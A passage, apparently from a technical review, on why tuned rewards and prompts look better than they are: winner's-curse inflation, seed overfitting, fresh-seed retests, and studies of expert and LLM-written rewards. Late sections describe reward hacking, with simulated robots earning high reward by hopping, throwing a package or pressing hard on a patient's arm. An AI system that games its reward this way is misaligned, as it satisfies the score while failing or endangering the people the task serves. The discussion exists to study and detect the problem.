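The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 reused items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77. On that task, the loop's score rose by 12.5 points with 16 items, although the instruction had not improved. Using more items led to larger real gains on TREC but had no clear benefit on the other tasks.

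Fine-tuning an already good reward is more like another of their experiments, in which a newer model started from a competent instruction. Over eight seeds with 16 items, the loops' reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were −1.5 and 0.2 points, neither distinguishable from zero.

### Lock-in and stricter rules

Once an instruction has been accepted because of a lucky score, later candidates have to beat that inflated score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It may block real improvements, but it also blocks harmful changes that are only moderately lucky. With 16 items, the gains from changes accepted against an instruction that had already won a round were overstated by 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 points expected on fresh items. The smaller overstatement is consistent with lock-in but doesn't prove it.

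Drawing new test items every round removes the luck carried over from earlier rounds. In one exploratory setting with three seeds, this raised the number of accepted changes from 16 to 33, but the final real gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 when the loop reused its items. One would expect this result if most proposals are harmful and each has a new chance of being accepted by luck.

Hu and Tang tried three rules that require stronger evidence before accepting a change, using complete runs with 16 items. A Bayesian rule, with a threshold set by a pilot study, ended 2.1 points below plain keep-if-better, with a standard error of 1.1. Choosing on half of the items and confirming on the other half ended 1.6 points below, with a standard error of 1.2. A 5% significance test did worst on TREC, losing 7.4 and 12.3 points. It accepted only three changes in 16 runs, whereas keep-if-better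 accepted 41 and so picked up large real gains in the early rounds.

When Hu and Tang tested single decisions on fresh items, the Bayesian rule beat keep-if-better by 0.77 points per decision. It avoided harm mainly by accepting fewer changes. This advantage disappeared over whole runs, perhaps because lock-in already acts like a threshold.

A tuning loop that validates on few items can also overstate its gain and still improve as much as one that validates on more. With 16 validation items, GEPA, a tool that optimises prompts, reported a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, but the real gain was 19.2. With 256 items, the reported and real gains nearly agreed, but the real gain was no larger. On the same budget, the smaller set allowed about ten times as many attempts at improvement.

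The noise in reward tuning is similar in size. The variances that Hu and Tang report imply a standard error of roughly 4 to 11 points for a difference measured on 16 items, and the block-pushing designer's standard error is 10 points with one run per weight. Selecting the best score also inflates it in the same way, so a reward loop that measures its progress by its best scores will overstate that progress.

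The results on acceptance rules are less certain to carry over, because they depend on how many proposals help and how large the first gains are. Luck also affects the scores differently, since an instruction gets nearly the same score whenever the loop tests it on the same items, while a reward's score changes with every new seed. The two cases are most alike when a designer trains every reward with the same seed or never retests the current reward.

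### Settings that work only with the tuning seeds

Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, tested this kind of selection with real training runs. They tuned the settings of learning algorithms, such as the learning rate, not reward weights. Three search methods each had a budget of ten full training runs, and the best setting then faced new seeds. These are the results for tuning on a single seed, averaged over five searches. The scores are costs, so lower is better:

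| Task | Search method | Cost on the tuning seed | Cost on new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a two-part arm (Acrobot) | Random search | 78 | 137 |
| | DEHB, which tries many settings briefly | 71 | 341 |
| | PB2, which adjusts settings during training | 305 | 354 |
| Balancing a pendulum | Random search | 89 | 168 |
| | DEHB | 112 | 151 |
| | PB2 | 78 | 841 |

The cost rose in all six cases, and the two settings that looked best in their tasks had the largest increases. Eimer and colleagues also saw top scores come from unstable settings that did poorly on most other seeds.

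The winner's curse explains why a search would prefer such settings. Suppose eight rewards average 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and eight others average 50% with a standard deviation of 20. If each is run once, the top score will be about 67% among the steady rewards and about 78% among the erratic ones, so the designer will usually pick an erratic reward, even though it is 10 points worse on average.

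Tuning on three seeds instead of one improved random search's score on new Acrobot seeds from 137 to 99, where lower is better. Eimer and colleagues found that results generally got worse with more than three seeds, and they suggest that averaging over many seeds makes the search harder. The evidence for a turning point at three seeds is weak. On the pendulum, random search scored 159 with three tuning seeds, 398 with five and 150 with ten, which looks more like noise than a trend.

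### Fresh seeds for the final comparison

The most reliable remedy is to retrain under both the old and the winning weights with seeds not used in the search, and to report only those results. Eimer and colleagues recommend separate tuning and test seeds as standard practice. In the block-pushing task, detecting a 5-point gain takes 18 new runs per weight with 1,000 episodes each, or 36 runs in all, which may well be more than the search used.

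Hu and Tang checked their loops by scoring the first and current instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used. This added only a tenth to the resources needed for a 16-item loop. It removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The remaining error is still about as large as the average real gain, so the check reveals inflated progress but cannot show whether a small gain is real.

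Rerunning the winning reward on fresh seeds corrects its score but doesn't show that the right reward was chosen. Patterson and colleagues warn that a designer who picks a setting from a few runs and then tests it in a hundred will get a narrow confidence interval for that setting, and may forget how uncertain the choice was. They suggest giving every candidate about ten runs, then repeatedly resampling those runs and picking the winner each time. The spread of the winners' scores then includes the uncertainty of the choice. Comparing 16 rewards this way takes about 160 runs.

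Both sides of a comparison also need the same amount of tuning. If a designer tries 16 rewards with a smoothness term and only one without it, the best of the 16 may win on fresh seeds because its other weights are better. The designer has then found a better reward but has little evidence about whether the smoothness term helps. Patterson and colleagues therefore recommend trying the same number of settings on both sides.

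If the designer adjusts the weights after a disappointing final comparison, the next final comparison needs new seeds, because the results on the old ones have already influenced the tuning.

### Shrinking the winner's score

A designer can also correct the score by calculation, pulling it towards the average of all candidates:

corrected score = average + s²/(s² + e²) × (winner's score − average)

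Suppose 16 rewards score 42% on average and the best one scores 57%. If the spread of their true scores is 5 points, one third of the winner's 15-point lead over the average is real, and its corrected score is 47%.

This takes no extra training, but the designer has to know s and e. The designer can estimate e from repeated runs under one reward, then estimate s² by subtracting e² from the variance of the 16 scores, which should give about 75 − 50 = 25 squared points. But when the true variance is 75, a variance estimated from 16 scores has a standard error of 27, so the estimate of s² could easily be zero or twice the true value.

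In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 items, shrinking reduced the average overstatement from 10.8 points to 0.7. Within individual settings, the remaining bias under keep-if-better still ranged from −8.5 to 5.8 points, partly because reused items shift all candidates' scores together, which shrinking cannot detect. When every reward has the same number of runs and the same noise, shrinking doesn't change the ranking, so it makes the designer's expectations more realistic but does not lead to a better choice.

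### Many short trials, few long ones

Successive halving gradually concentrates a fixed budget on promising candidates. As *Efficient and Generalizable Tuning Strategies for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2021) describes it, every candidate first gets an equal share, the best half or third advances, and this repeats until one is left.

Suppose that one of 16 rewards is 5 points better than the other 15, which are identical. With one run each, it wins only 18% of the time. The designer can spend 64 runs evenly or by halving, where 16 rewards get one run each, the best eight get two new runs, the best four get four, and the last two get eight:

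| Plan | Training runs | Chance of picking the better reward |
|---|---|---|
| One run per reward | 16 | 18% |
| Four runs per reward | 64 | 39% |
| Halving, judged on each round's new runs | 64 | 50% |

Halving uses the budget better, but it drops the best reward in the first cut a quarter of the time. Even the final stage picks the higher of two noisy scores, so the winner still needs to be confirmed on fresh seeds.

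More often, designers save training steps rather than runs by stopping weak candidates early. This works if the early leaders stay ahead. *Timestep Weighting* (2026) used successive halving to choose a training setting for image generators and robots, with about half the training needed to try every candidate. The chosen setting matched or beat a standard reference on most tasks, but on one robot halving missed the best setting. *Hyperband* (2016) repeats successive halving with different trade-offs between the number of candidates and the training each one gets, so the designer doesn't have to guess how long to train candidates before comparing them fairly.

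*ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea directly to rewards. The method trains one policy under each candidate reward and repeatedly uses the task metric to choose which policy to train further. It matched rewards written by experts with up to eight times less computing. Zhang and colleagues warn that early scores can mislead, and their mathematical guarantee assumes that one reward is, on average, ahead of the others at every stage. A reward term that slows learning at first but leads to a better policy would violate that assumption.

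### Reusing a held-out set

*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes an algorithm for consulting the same held-out data many times. The algorithm compares a result on the working data with the same result on the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, it returns only the working result, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out data. If they disagree, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. A limit on the number of disagreements keeps the analyst from gradually fitting the held-out data.

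This method could be worthwhile for a language model with a fixed collection of test problems, because good new problems are expensive. But the added noise is tolerable only with a large held-out set, probably thousands of problems rather than 30. The method also offers little protection against luck in training, because every new reward needs new training runs regardless of the test set. The designer can use new seeds for those runs without any extra training.

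### Writing the plan down first

The easiest remedy is to write a short plan for the final comparison before it starts. For the block-pushing arm, the plan might specify the success rate of the last saved policy as the measure, a fixed training length, 18 new seeds per weight and the same 1,000 start positions for every policy. Failed runs would count at whatever score they reach, and no seeds could be added later. Simmons and colleagues ask researchers to fix the stopping rule in advance, report every measure and condition, and give the results with any excluded data included.

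The plan only needs to cover the confirmatory comparison. Gelman and Loken consider it reasonable to refine a hypothesis in light of the data, and a designer who couldn't react to strange behavior in a video would tune badly. A plan can't make a small comparison more precise or remove a confounder, and it doesn't help if the designer runs the planned comparison three times without disclosing the repeats.

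In Hu and Tang's exploratory runs with three seeds, keep-if-better on 16 items seemed to make the Banking77 instruction 5.4 points worse while the loop reported progress. They made this a hypothesis of their planned study and tested it with eight new seeds. The loss was 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.7, and they reported that the effect had not replicated.

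## Do rewards tuned by experts and by language models hold up?

A tuned reward can do worse than expected in a retest for three reasons. Its good score may have been luck. It may work only with a particular learning setup, such as one algorithm or learning rate. Or it may specify the wrong task, in which case better training only makes the unwanted behaviour more reliable. Studies of human and automated reward design have found all three problems, though a headline figure often combines them.

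### The same rewards under different learning setups

Booth and colleagues tested whether results depend on the setup in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner, water is in another, and walls block some moves. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and only while it isn't thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 and then has to return to the water. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

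A reward here is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Each number can take nine values, which gives 6,561 rewards. Booth and colleagues dropped those that obviously favour staying at the water, which left 5,196, and trained ten agents under each with Q-learning, a simple algorithm. They added up the task metric over the whole of training, so fast learning counts as well as a good final policy. Then they changed one setting and repeated the experiment. To compare algorithms, they used 107 rewards that experts had written.

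They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of reward pairs that two setups put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones:

| Setups compared | Rewards | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
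| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

PPO, A2C and DDQN are common algorithms for training neural networks. A τ of 0.07 means that the two setups agree on which reward is better in about 54% of pairs, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

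Luck also pushes τ towards zero, because even two batches of ten runs in the same setup would rank the rewards somewhat differently. The table has no such comparison, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the settings. But Booth and colleagues retested the extreme cases with 1,000 new agents each, and those results leave no doubt that the ranking depends on the settings. One reward gave −1 in three of the states and 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty. Its agents averaged about 6 steps without hunger per episode with a discount of 0.99 and 47 with a discount of 0.8. In 16 of 18 other retests, the best reward for one setup significantly beat a top-three reward from another.

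A further retest shows the winner's curse. Among the 107 expert rewards, the one with the largest gap between DDQN and A2C had scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 new runs, it averaged about 139,000 with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C. The reward did suit DDQN better, but nearly half of the original gap had been luck.

These results also complicate comparisons between algorithms. Booth and colleagues point out that if a designer tunes a reward for one algorithm, then removes part of the algorithm to see whether that part matters, a drop in performance may only mean that the reward suited the complete version. Similarly, if the designer of the block-pushing arm changes the learning rate after tuning the reaching weight, the old evidence about that weight may no longer apply.

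### How much of the 68% could be chance?

The 30 experts in Booth and colleagues' hour-long exercise, most of them PhD students, worked on the same task and could choose the algorithm and its settings as well as the reward. Afterwards, the researchers trained new agents on every reward each participant had tried, ten times with each of three standard algorithms. They counted a participant as overfitting if any rejected reward beat the submitted one by 20,000 points under at least one algorithm. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one valid in the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) met this definition.

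The definition gives each participant many chances to qualify. Someone who tried four rewards has three rejected ones to compare under three algorithms, and any one of those nine comparisons is enough to qualify. The threshold of 20,000 points is also low, since over 5,000 training episodes it amounts to four extra steps without hunger per 200-step episode.

Suppose that four rewards are equally good under all three algorithms, so that the ten-run averages differ only by luck. The share of participants who would still count as overfitting depends on the noise:

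| Standard error of a ten-run average | Standard deviation of single runs, in steps per episode | Counted as overfitting by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 points | 3 | 2% |
| 10,000 points | 6 | 44% |
| 14,000 points | 9 | 68% |
| 20,000 points | 13 | 83% |

Luck alone could therefore produce the reported figure if single runs typically varied by about nine steps out of 200. The drop from 232,055 to 139,000 suggests that at least some rewards are noisier than that.

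Some individual cases are clearly real. One participant tried a reward that averaged 138,092 points with DDQN, then submitted one that averaged 1,031. Scores can't be negative, so all ten runs under the submitted reward must have failed almost completely. Its four values were −5, 15, 5 and 100, and their large size is a likely reason for the failures.

The retest also ignored the algorithm and settings that the participant had used. Some participants may have fitted the reward to their own setup, and others may have chosen the worse reward. Choosing the worse one would have been easy, because the software moved the food and water to new random corners for every new agent. On the smaller grid, the walk between them took from three to nine steps. If an expert saw the second agent do better than the first, the second may have had an easier layout. The 68% therefore mixes real dependence on the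 algorithm, luck in the retest and poor choices during the session, and the published count doesn't separate them.

### Experts who specified the wrong task

The finding about invalid rewards is more reliable, because it did not depend on luck in training. Booth and colleagues used value iteration, a planning method that works well on small problems, to compute a near-optimal policy for each submitted reward and discount. They counted a reward as valid in a layout if this policy did as well on the task metric as one computed from the metric itself. When food and water were close together, 25 of the 30 participants had a valid reward, but only 14 (47%) had one that was valid in every layout.

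The usual mistake was to score each state by how good it is to be in, without considering how the scores add up over an episode. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants did this, while 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. These scores rank the states sensibly, but an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 on most steps, up to 60 points per episode, without ever eating. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only a 39% chance of getting there before it becomes thirsty again, and it loses a point on every step when it is both hungry and thirsty, so the optimal policy is to stay at the water.

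Whether a reward is valid can depend on the environment. Another participant's reward was valid with food and water in adjacent corners but invalid with them in opposite corners, where the agent again earned the most reward by staying at the water. A designer who trained agents only with food and water in adjacent corners would not have seen the problem, however many seeds they used. The participant had said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, yet the submitted reward gave 0.5 for that state.

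Participants didn't need to shape the reward, since all the available algorithms could learn from the task metric, but 97% of them did. The study covers one small task and one hour of work, so the 47% is not an estimate for professional projects. However, real tasks usually have far more layouts in which a reward can go wrong.

### Automated rewards on new seeds

In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) checked whether automatically designed rewards work beyond the seed used to find them. They ran Eureka ten times on each of five simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to opening a cabinet. They did the same with their own method, LEARN-Opt, in which the language model also invents the measures for judging agents. Every training run during the search used the same seed. Afterwards, they trained agents again on each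 final reward, using that seed and four new ones.

For both methods, the average reward did worse than the simulator's default reward on all five tasks. This was true on the old seed as well as the new ones, so fitting to one seed can't be the main explanation. Most of the searches didn't find a good reward. The best of LEARN-Opt's ten rewards beat the default on three tasks, but Cardenoso and Caarls chose the best by its score on the same new seeds they reported, so that score is again subject to the winner's curse.

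By contrast, Ma and colleagues reported that Eureka beat expert rewards on 83% of 29 tasks. They used GPT-4 and twice as many candidates per round as Cardenoso and Caarls, who used GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model. Both results may be right, but the later one, from Cardenoso and Caarls, shows how much the result of a single search can vary.

### Do component statistics help?

Ma and colleagues tested the value of component statistics by removing them. In this ablation, GPT-4 saw only the task metric at intervals during training. The average score over the nine tasks of one benchmark fell by 28.6%, with the largest losses on tasks where the robot has many joints. The score measures how far a reward improves on the sparse task metric, relative to the improvement from an expert's reward:

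(method − sparse) / |expert − sparse|

When the expert's reward barely outperforms the sparse one on a task, the ratio's denominator is small, so the ratio magnifies modest differences. An average over nine such ratios can therefore depend heavily on one or two tasks.

A much broader test, in the October 2026 paper *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, gives component statistics less support. The paper's benchmark, BIRD, runs different methods with the same feedback and training budgets. The paper first compares six published methods on 21 robot tasks. REvolve, which keeps a population of rewards and recombines them, did best on three of the four task groups. No other method was consistently ahead of the rest.

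The paper then tests 30 individual design choices by switching each one on in up to three methods, on nine tasks with five searches per setting. Four clearly helped:

- keeping the saved policy that earned the most under its own reward, instead of the last one
- summarising the feedback for the language model
- choosing between candidates by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of the search

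Feedback on individual components was not among them, either alone or together with an instruction to report each component separately.

If none of the choices in the 30 comparisons had any effect and the 95% intervals were exact, an average of 0.75 would look clearly helpful by luck, and four or more would in less than 1% of such studies. But the intervals are too narrow because they come from resampling only nine tasks. With intervals this narrow, a choice with no effect would look clearly helpful about 5% of the time instead of 2.5%, so on average one or two would look helpful by luck, and four or more would in about 6% of studies. The comparisons also share baselines, and an unlucky baseline makes many choices look good at once. Most of the four choices that looked clearly helpful probably do help, but one or two may not.

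The other 26 choices may still be useful. A choice that helps a lot on three tasks and does nothing on six can easily have an interval that includes zero. Eureka's result could therefore still hold, particularly as Ma and colleagues saw the largest effect with many-jointed robots and BIRD's nine tasks include no robot hands. BIRD also uses Claude Opus 5, which is far more capable than the GPT-4 of 2023 and may need less help to write a good reward.

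Neither ablation shows whether the language model reads the statistics correctly, because both measure how good the reward is at the end of a search. Selection can improve the reward during a search even if half of the edits are based on misread statistics.

### Revising a reward or drawing a new one

If edits based on feedback are worth making, revising a reward should work better than writing more rewards from scratch and keeping the best. Ma and colleagues found that two rounds of 16 candidates led to better rewards than one round of 32 on both of their benchmarks.

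*A Bird's-Eye View* repeats this comparison with Eureka on ten robot-arm tasks. With 16 candidates in total, the number of rounds made no clear difference on seven tasks. On the other three, one round without feedback did worst. With 80 candidates, ten rounds of eight and a single round of 80 had average success rates within about one percentage point of each other. Feedback therefore seems to matter most on hard tasks when there are few candidates, and a designer who can test 80 may do equally well without it.

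Wang and colleagues studied reward revision in their key-and-door and corridor grid worlds. Their system trains an agent briefly, applies simple rules to diagnose what is wrong with the reward, and asks the language model for a new version, up to three times. Over ten runs each, success rose from 58.3% with unrevised rewards to 97.6% in the key-and-door task and from 31.2% to 86.7% in the corridor task, gains too large to be due to chance alone.

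The prompts were different, however. The model that revised its reward had also received a list of common mistakes, and the model that wrote only one version had not. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a stricter comparison in which both versions started from the same prompt, the same first reward and the same seed:

| Language model and task | Success, unrevised | Success, revised | Difference in points (95% interval) |
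|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, key and door | 79.2% | 94.6% | 15.4 (−5.5 to 43.8) |
| Haiku 4.5, corridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 (−40.3 to 30.5) |
| Opus 5, key and door | 91.1% | 99.9% | 8.8 (−0.3 to 26.7) |
| Opus 5, corridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | 15.7 (3.7 to 29.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, key and door | 99.5% | 99.6% | 0.1 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, corridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | 15.2 (−25.1 to 51.9) |

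None of the six differences is significant after a correction for the number of tests. But this is weak evidence that revision doesn't work, because the experiment had little chance of detecting an improvement. With Opus 5 in the corridor, four of the ten pairs improved and six were tied. With only four untied pairs, the test that Wang and colleagues used can't give a p-value below 2/16, or 0.125, and the correction multiplies this by six. With Haiku in the corridor, the true gain would have to be about 50 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

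Simple selection was competitive here too. Writing three rewards and keeping the best gave 92.3% success in the key-and-door task and 60.1% in the corridor. Another test compared a small population of rewards without diagnoses against diagnosis and revision, using the same number of language-model calls and training episodes. The population averaged 98.4% and 61.7%, and diagnosis and revision averaged 94.6% and 46.5%. Ten pairs of runs were too few to show which method was better.

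In *A Bird's-Eye View*, five rounds of revision brought rewards for robot-arm tasks no closer to the benchmark's own reward. The paper measures closeness with the EPIC distance, which compares two rewards after removing any potential-based shaping. The distance is 0 for rewards with the same optimal policies and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. The rewards from three methods were about 0.2 from the benchmark's, and those from a fourth about 0.3. With revision, the distance fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of method and task, which is what chance would produce, and rose in ten.

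This means that a rising score is not evidence that the weights are converging on a correct set of values. It doesn't prove that the edits were noise, since a reward can be good without resembling the benchmark's, and distance from the benchmark's reward had almost no correlation with performance.

### A rule that never fired

Wang and colleagues also removed each of their system's three diagnostic rules in turn to see what it contributes. The rule that detects a learning plateau applies only after 1,000 episodes, and the trial runs lasted 500, so it had never fired. Removing it could not have affected the results, yet success in the corridor task fell from 71% to 18%. The 53-point drop came from new language-model outputs and new training runs.

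Wang and colleagues noticed this and did not interpret the result as causal. A designer who didn't know the rule was inactive could reasonably have called it essential. Each average came from three runs, and individual runs in this task have a standard deviation of about 40 points, so the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 33 points. Removing the rule for detecting reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward without doing the task, raised success from 71% to 100%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rule was raising false alarms, but the 29-point rise is less than one standard error, so noise alone could explain it.

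Across the paper's experiments, the same system with the same default settings scored 87%, 71%, 55%, 53%, 40% and 35% in the corridor. The headline result is the 87%, which comes from ten runs, while each of the others comes from three to five. It therefore deserves more weight than any other single score, but someone who repeats the experiment should probably expect a lower one.

The reward-hacking rule did raise false alarms elsewhere. It issues a warning when the average reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. Wang and colleagues also used it on two simulated runners, which are scored by distance and speed and have no success criterion. The software recorded their success rate as zero while their rewards reached about 2,000, so the warning appeared in every round. In response, the language model removed reward terms that had been helping the agent learn.

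More data would not have prevented this mistake, because the rule was wrong about the task in the same way every time. The two runners' scores don't clearly show that the revisions were faulty, or how much harm they did. One runner's average return was 2,040 with the faulty revisions and 2,190 without any, a difference smaller than its standard error of about 250. The other runner did slightly better with the faulty revisions.

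### Tuning the method itself

After testing the 30 choices, *A Bird's-Eye View* combines some of them into a better method by the same kind of trial and error that designers use on rewards. The search started from RDA, the method in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026). It covered 24 configurations on four difficult robot-arm tasks, with three to seven repetitions each, and stopped when one beat RDA by more than 20 percentage points in average success.

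The winning configuration led by 21 points, with a 95% interval from 11 to 32. If all 24 configurations had been no better than RDA, the best would still have led by about 11 points on average, so up to half of the lead could be luck. The winner also trained 40 policies per search, while most of the others trained 24 to 30.

The intermediate results were also noisy. One early configuration added a check on each reward before training, using recordings of an expert policy, and seemed to gain 13 points. The check then rejected none of about 600 rewards. It could still have helped, because the language model was given each reward's scores on the recordings, but later comparisons gave conflicting results. Removing the check made no difference in one pair of configurations and reduced the lead over RDA from 13 points to 1 in another.

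The final result is credible because it held up on tasks that the search had not used. The winning configuration and a variant that selects by the benchmark's own reward came first and second among all methods over 21 tasks. They kept those places after the paper excluded all seven tasks used at any point in development. The search may have misjudged several individual choices and still found a better combination.

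### High scores for the wrong behaviour

All these comparisons treat the score as an accurate measure of performance. Two of the people who built BIRD watched 257 recorded episodes without knowing which method had produced them. They rated whether the agent did the task and whether it did so naturally, meaning as they would expect. Nine of 67 recordings of humanoid robots that were supposed to walk or crawl earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural.

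The benchmark's reward allows this behaviour. Hand-written policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much reward, so a bad training run can't explain it. In another simulation, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

RDA tries to catch such problems by watching the agent. A model that can interpret video splits the instruction into subtasks, scores recorded episodes on each one and describes what went wrong. The language model then revises the reward. Lee and colleagues argue that numerical feedback can't catch these problems, because different failures may produce the same component statistics. In one task, a humanoid had to walk up to a package and push it gently to a target. Agents trained on Eureka's rewards threw the package there, which counts as a success.

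On four humanoid tasks, RDA scored 0.70 for following the instruction and Eureka scored 0.47, although RDA's success rate was slightly lower. On 12 shorter tasks with a robot arm, the scores were closer, at 0.95 for RDA and 0.87 for Eureka. Lee and colleagues also added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time on two tasks, with three seeds. Continuing from the previous best policy raised the instruction score from 0.31 to 0.35. Adding the video analysis then raised it to 0.82 and increased the success rate from 55% to 83%. Three seeds are probably enough to establish such a large increase in the instruction score.

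However, the measure favours RDA. One vision model picks RDA's rewards by how well the agent carries out the instruction, and another rates the final agents on nearly the same question, which Eureka never selects for. The vision model in BIRD was also least accurate for high-scoring agents, where accuracy mattered most. Its ratings for them differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly twice as much as for the others. Some of what matters, such as the force on a patient's arm, is hardly visible in a video.

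Watching the agent still gives only observational evidence, subject to confounding and the selection of clips, but it can suggest a more specific change than a correlation can. In the package task, the video model detected that the robot was leaning on the box with its torso. The language model then changed the reward so that the robot earned it for pushing the box forward only when both hands were touching the box. A designer who had seen only a low hand-contact total might have raised the weight on hand contact, which would have left the robot free to push with its torso.

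### The missing count

No study has measured what share of individual weight changes were real improvements. Existing experiments compare final rewards, whole search methods or extreme cases. A search can reach the same good final score whether it made three useful changes and ten useless ones, or started with a lucky first draft and made no useful changes.

Booth and colleagues had the sequence of rewards that each expert tried, and they trained ten agents on each reward with each of three algorithms. Comparing each reward with the one before it would give a first estimate of how often an expert's change helped, although not for the algorithm and settings that the expert was using at the time.

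Testing the changes made by automated searches is feasible. A five-round search that keeps one reward per round contains at most four changes. Testing them takes 90 new runs, 18 for each of the five rewards, which is enough to detect a 5-point gain in the block-pushing example. Twenty-five searches would supply up to 100 changes and take 2,250 runs, about 4% of the number of policies trained for the main experiments in *A Bird's-Eye View*. Many of those changes would alter several terms at once, so to get a figure for single weights, an experimenter would have to split them up and test each part separately.

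## Which experiments show what a reward term does?

The most reliable way to find out what a weight does is to assign it to training runs at random. For the block-pushing arm, a short program could shuffle a list of 36 planned runs, give half a reaching weight of 1 and the other half a weight of 2, and start each run with its own seed. If the two groups differ by more than chance would explain, the weight caused the difference.

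Most sources of confounding disappear. Both groups get the same mix of near and far starts and train for the same time. Success can't influence a weight that the program set beforehand. Some runs still end with better policies than others, but any difference in skill between the groups now comes from luck or the weight.

In a simulator, using fresh seeds under each weight prevents most confounding even without shuffling the order of the runs. Shuffling protects against changes that the designer doesn't control or notice, such as a simulator update halfway through the experiment or a new version of the model that grades answers. If all the old-weight runs come first, any such change will look like an effect of the new weight. The comparison still has to include failed runs.

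A randomised comparison gives the total effect of a weight in one learning setup but doesn't show how the effect comes about, so it helps to check whether the weight changed its target behaviour. *Search-G1* (2026) studies a language model that answers questions with a search tool. It reports that, averaged over four runs, the model searched more and gave fewer correct answers when the reward had no penalty for searching. The increase in searches suggests that the penalty had been working as intended. If a designer removes a term and its target behaviour stays the same, a change in the success rate is more likely to be noise.

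### Removing a term or adding it

Researchers usually test a term by removing it from the full reward. *LatentWeave* (2026) does this for a model that reasons about images, whose reward combines four checks. Removing any one check lowered accuracy on two benchmarks by 0.4 to 1.9 points, averaged over three seeds. If single runs have a standard deviation of one point, each difference has a standard error of 0.8 points, and only the effect of removing the correctness check is distinguishable from noise. All four comparisons also use the same full-reward runs, so chance variation in those runs shifts all four differences in the same direction.

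Even without noise, removing a term from the full reward and adding it to a bare one can give different answers. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, a simulated person uses a joystick to park a toy car. Success was 100% with distance terms and a completion bonus, 40% with the distance terms alone and 0% with the bonus alone. Assuming that an agent with no reward never parks the car, the effects are:

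| Part of the reward | Added to an empty reward | Removed from the full reward |
|---|---|---|
| Distance terms | +40 points | −100 points |
| Bonus | 0 points | −60 points |

The bonus has no effect on its own because the agent never gets the car to the target to receive it. The drops from the two removals add up to 160 points, although the full reward achieves only 100, so the drop from removing a term does not measure that term's share of the score.

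Weights can interact in the same way. In the study's button-pressing task, the distance weight hardly mattered until the reward included a penalty on joint acceleration. With that penalty, a distance weight of 0.2 or less could make the agent fail.

Sometimes even the sign changes. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained agents to follow an invisible path across a grid. A wrong step resets the agent's position but not the path, so the agent has to remember what it has learned. They tested a bonus for seeing something new within the episode, with and without a term that pays for progress along the path. These are the success rates for one type of memory network, with ten seeds per combination:

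| Reward | Without novelty bonus | With novelty bonus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 16% | 56% | +40 points |
| Success and progress | 75% | 61% | −14 points |

The bonus helps when added to the bare reward but hurts in the fuller reward, so whether a designer should keep it depends on the other terms. Malegaonkar and colleagues suggest that the bonus interferes once the progress term already teaches the agent the path.

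The full experiment on this task combined five networks and four rewards, with and without this bonus, in 400 runs. The bonus's average effect explained 19% of the variance in success, and its interactions with the network and the reward explained 27%. Variation between seeds explained only about 3%.

Another common approach is to add terms one after another. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026) did this in seven steps for a trading agent. Performance fell at the second step, recovered, dipped at the sixth and was best at the seventh. The paper attributes this pattern to interactions between terms, but terms that don't interact would also produce it if some help and others hurt. Distinguishing the two explanations requires training with combinations of terms that the sequence skips.

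### Changing one weight changes the scale

Doubling one weight changes the balance between the terms and usually the overall size of the reward. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it can affect training. In some algorithms, larger rewards cause larger updates or outweigh a fixed incentive to explore. Other algorithms divide the reward by its standard deviation, so raising one weight reduces the influence of the others.

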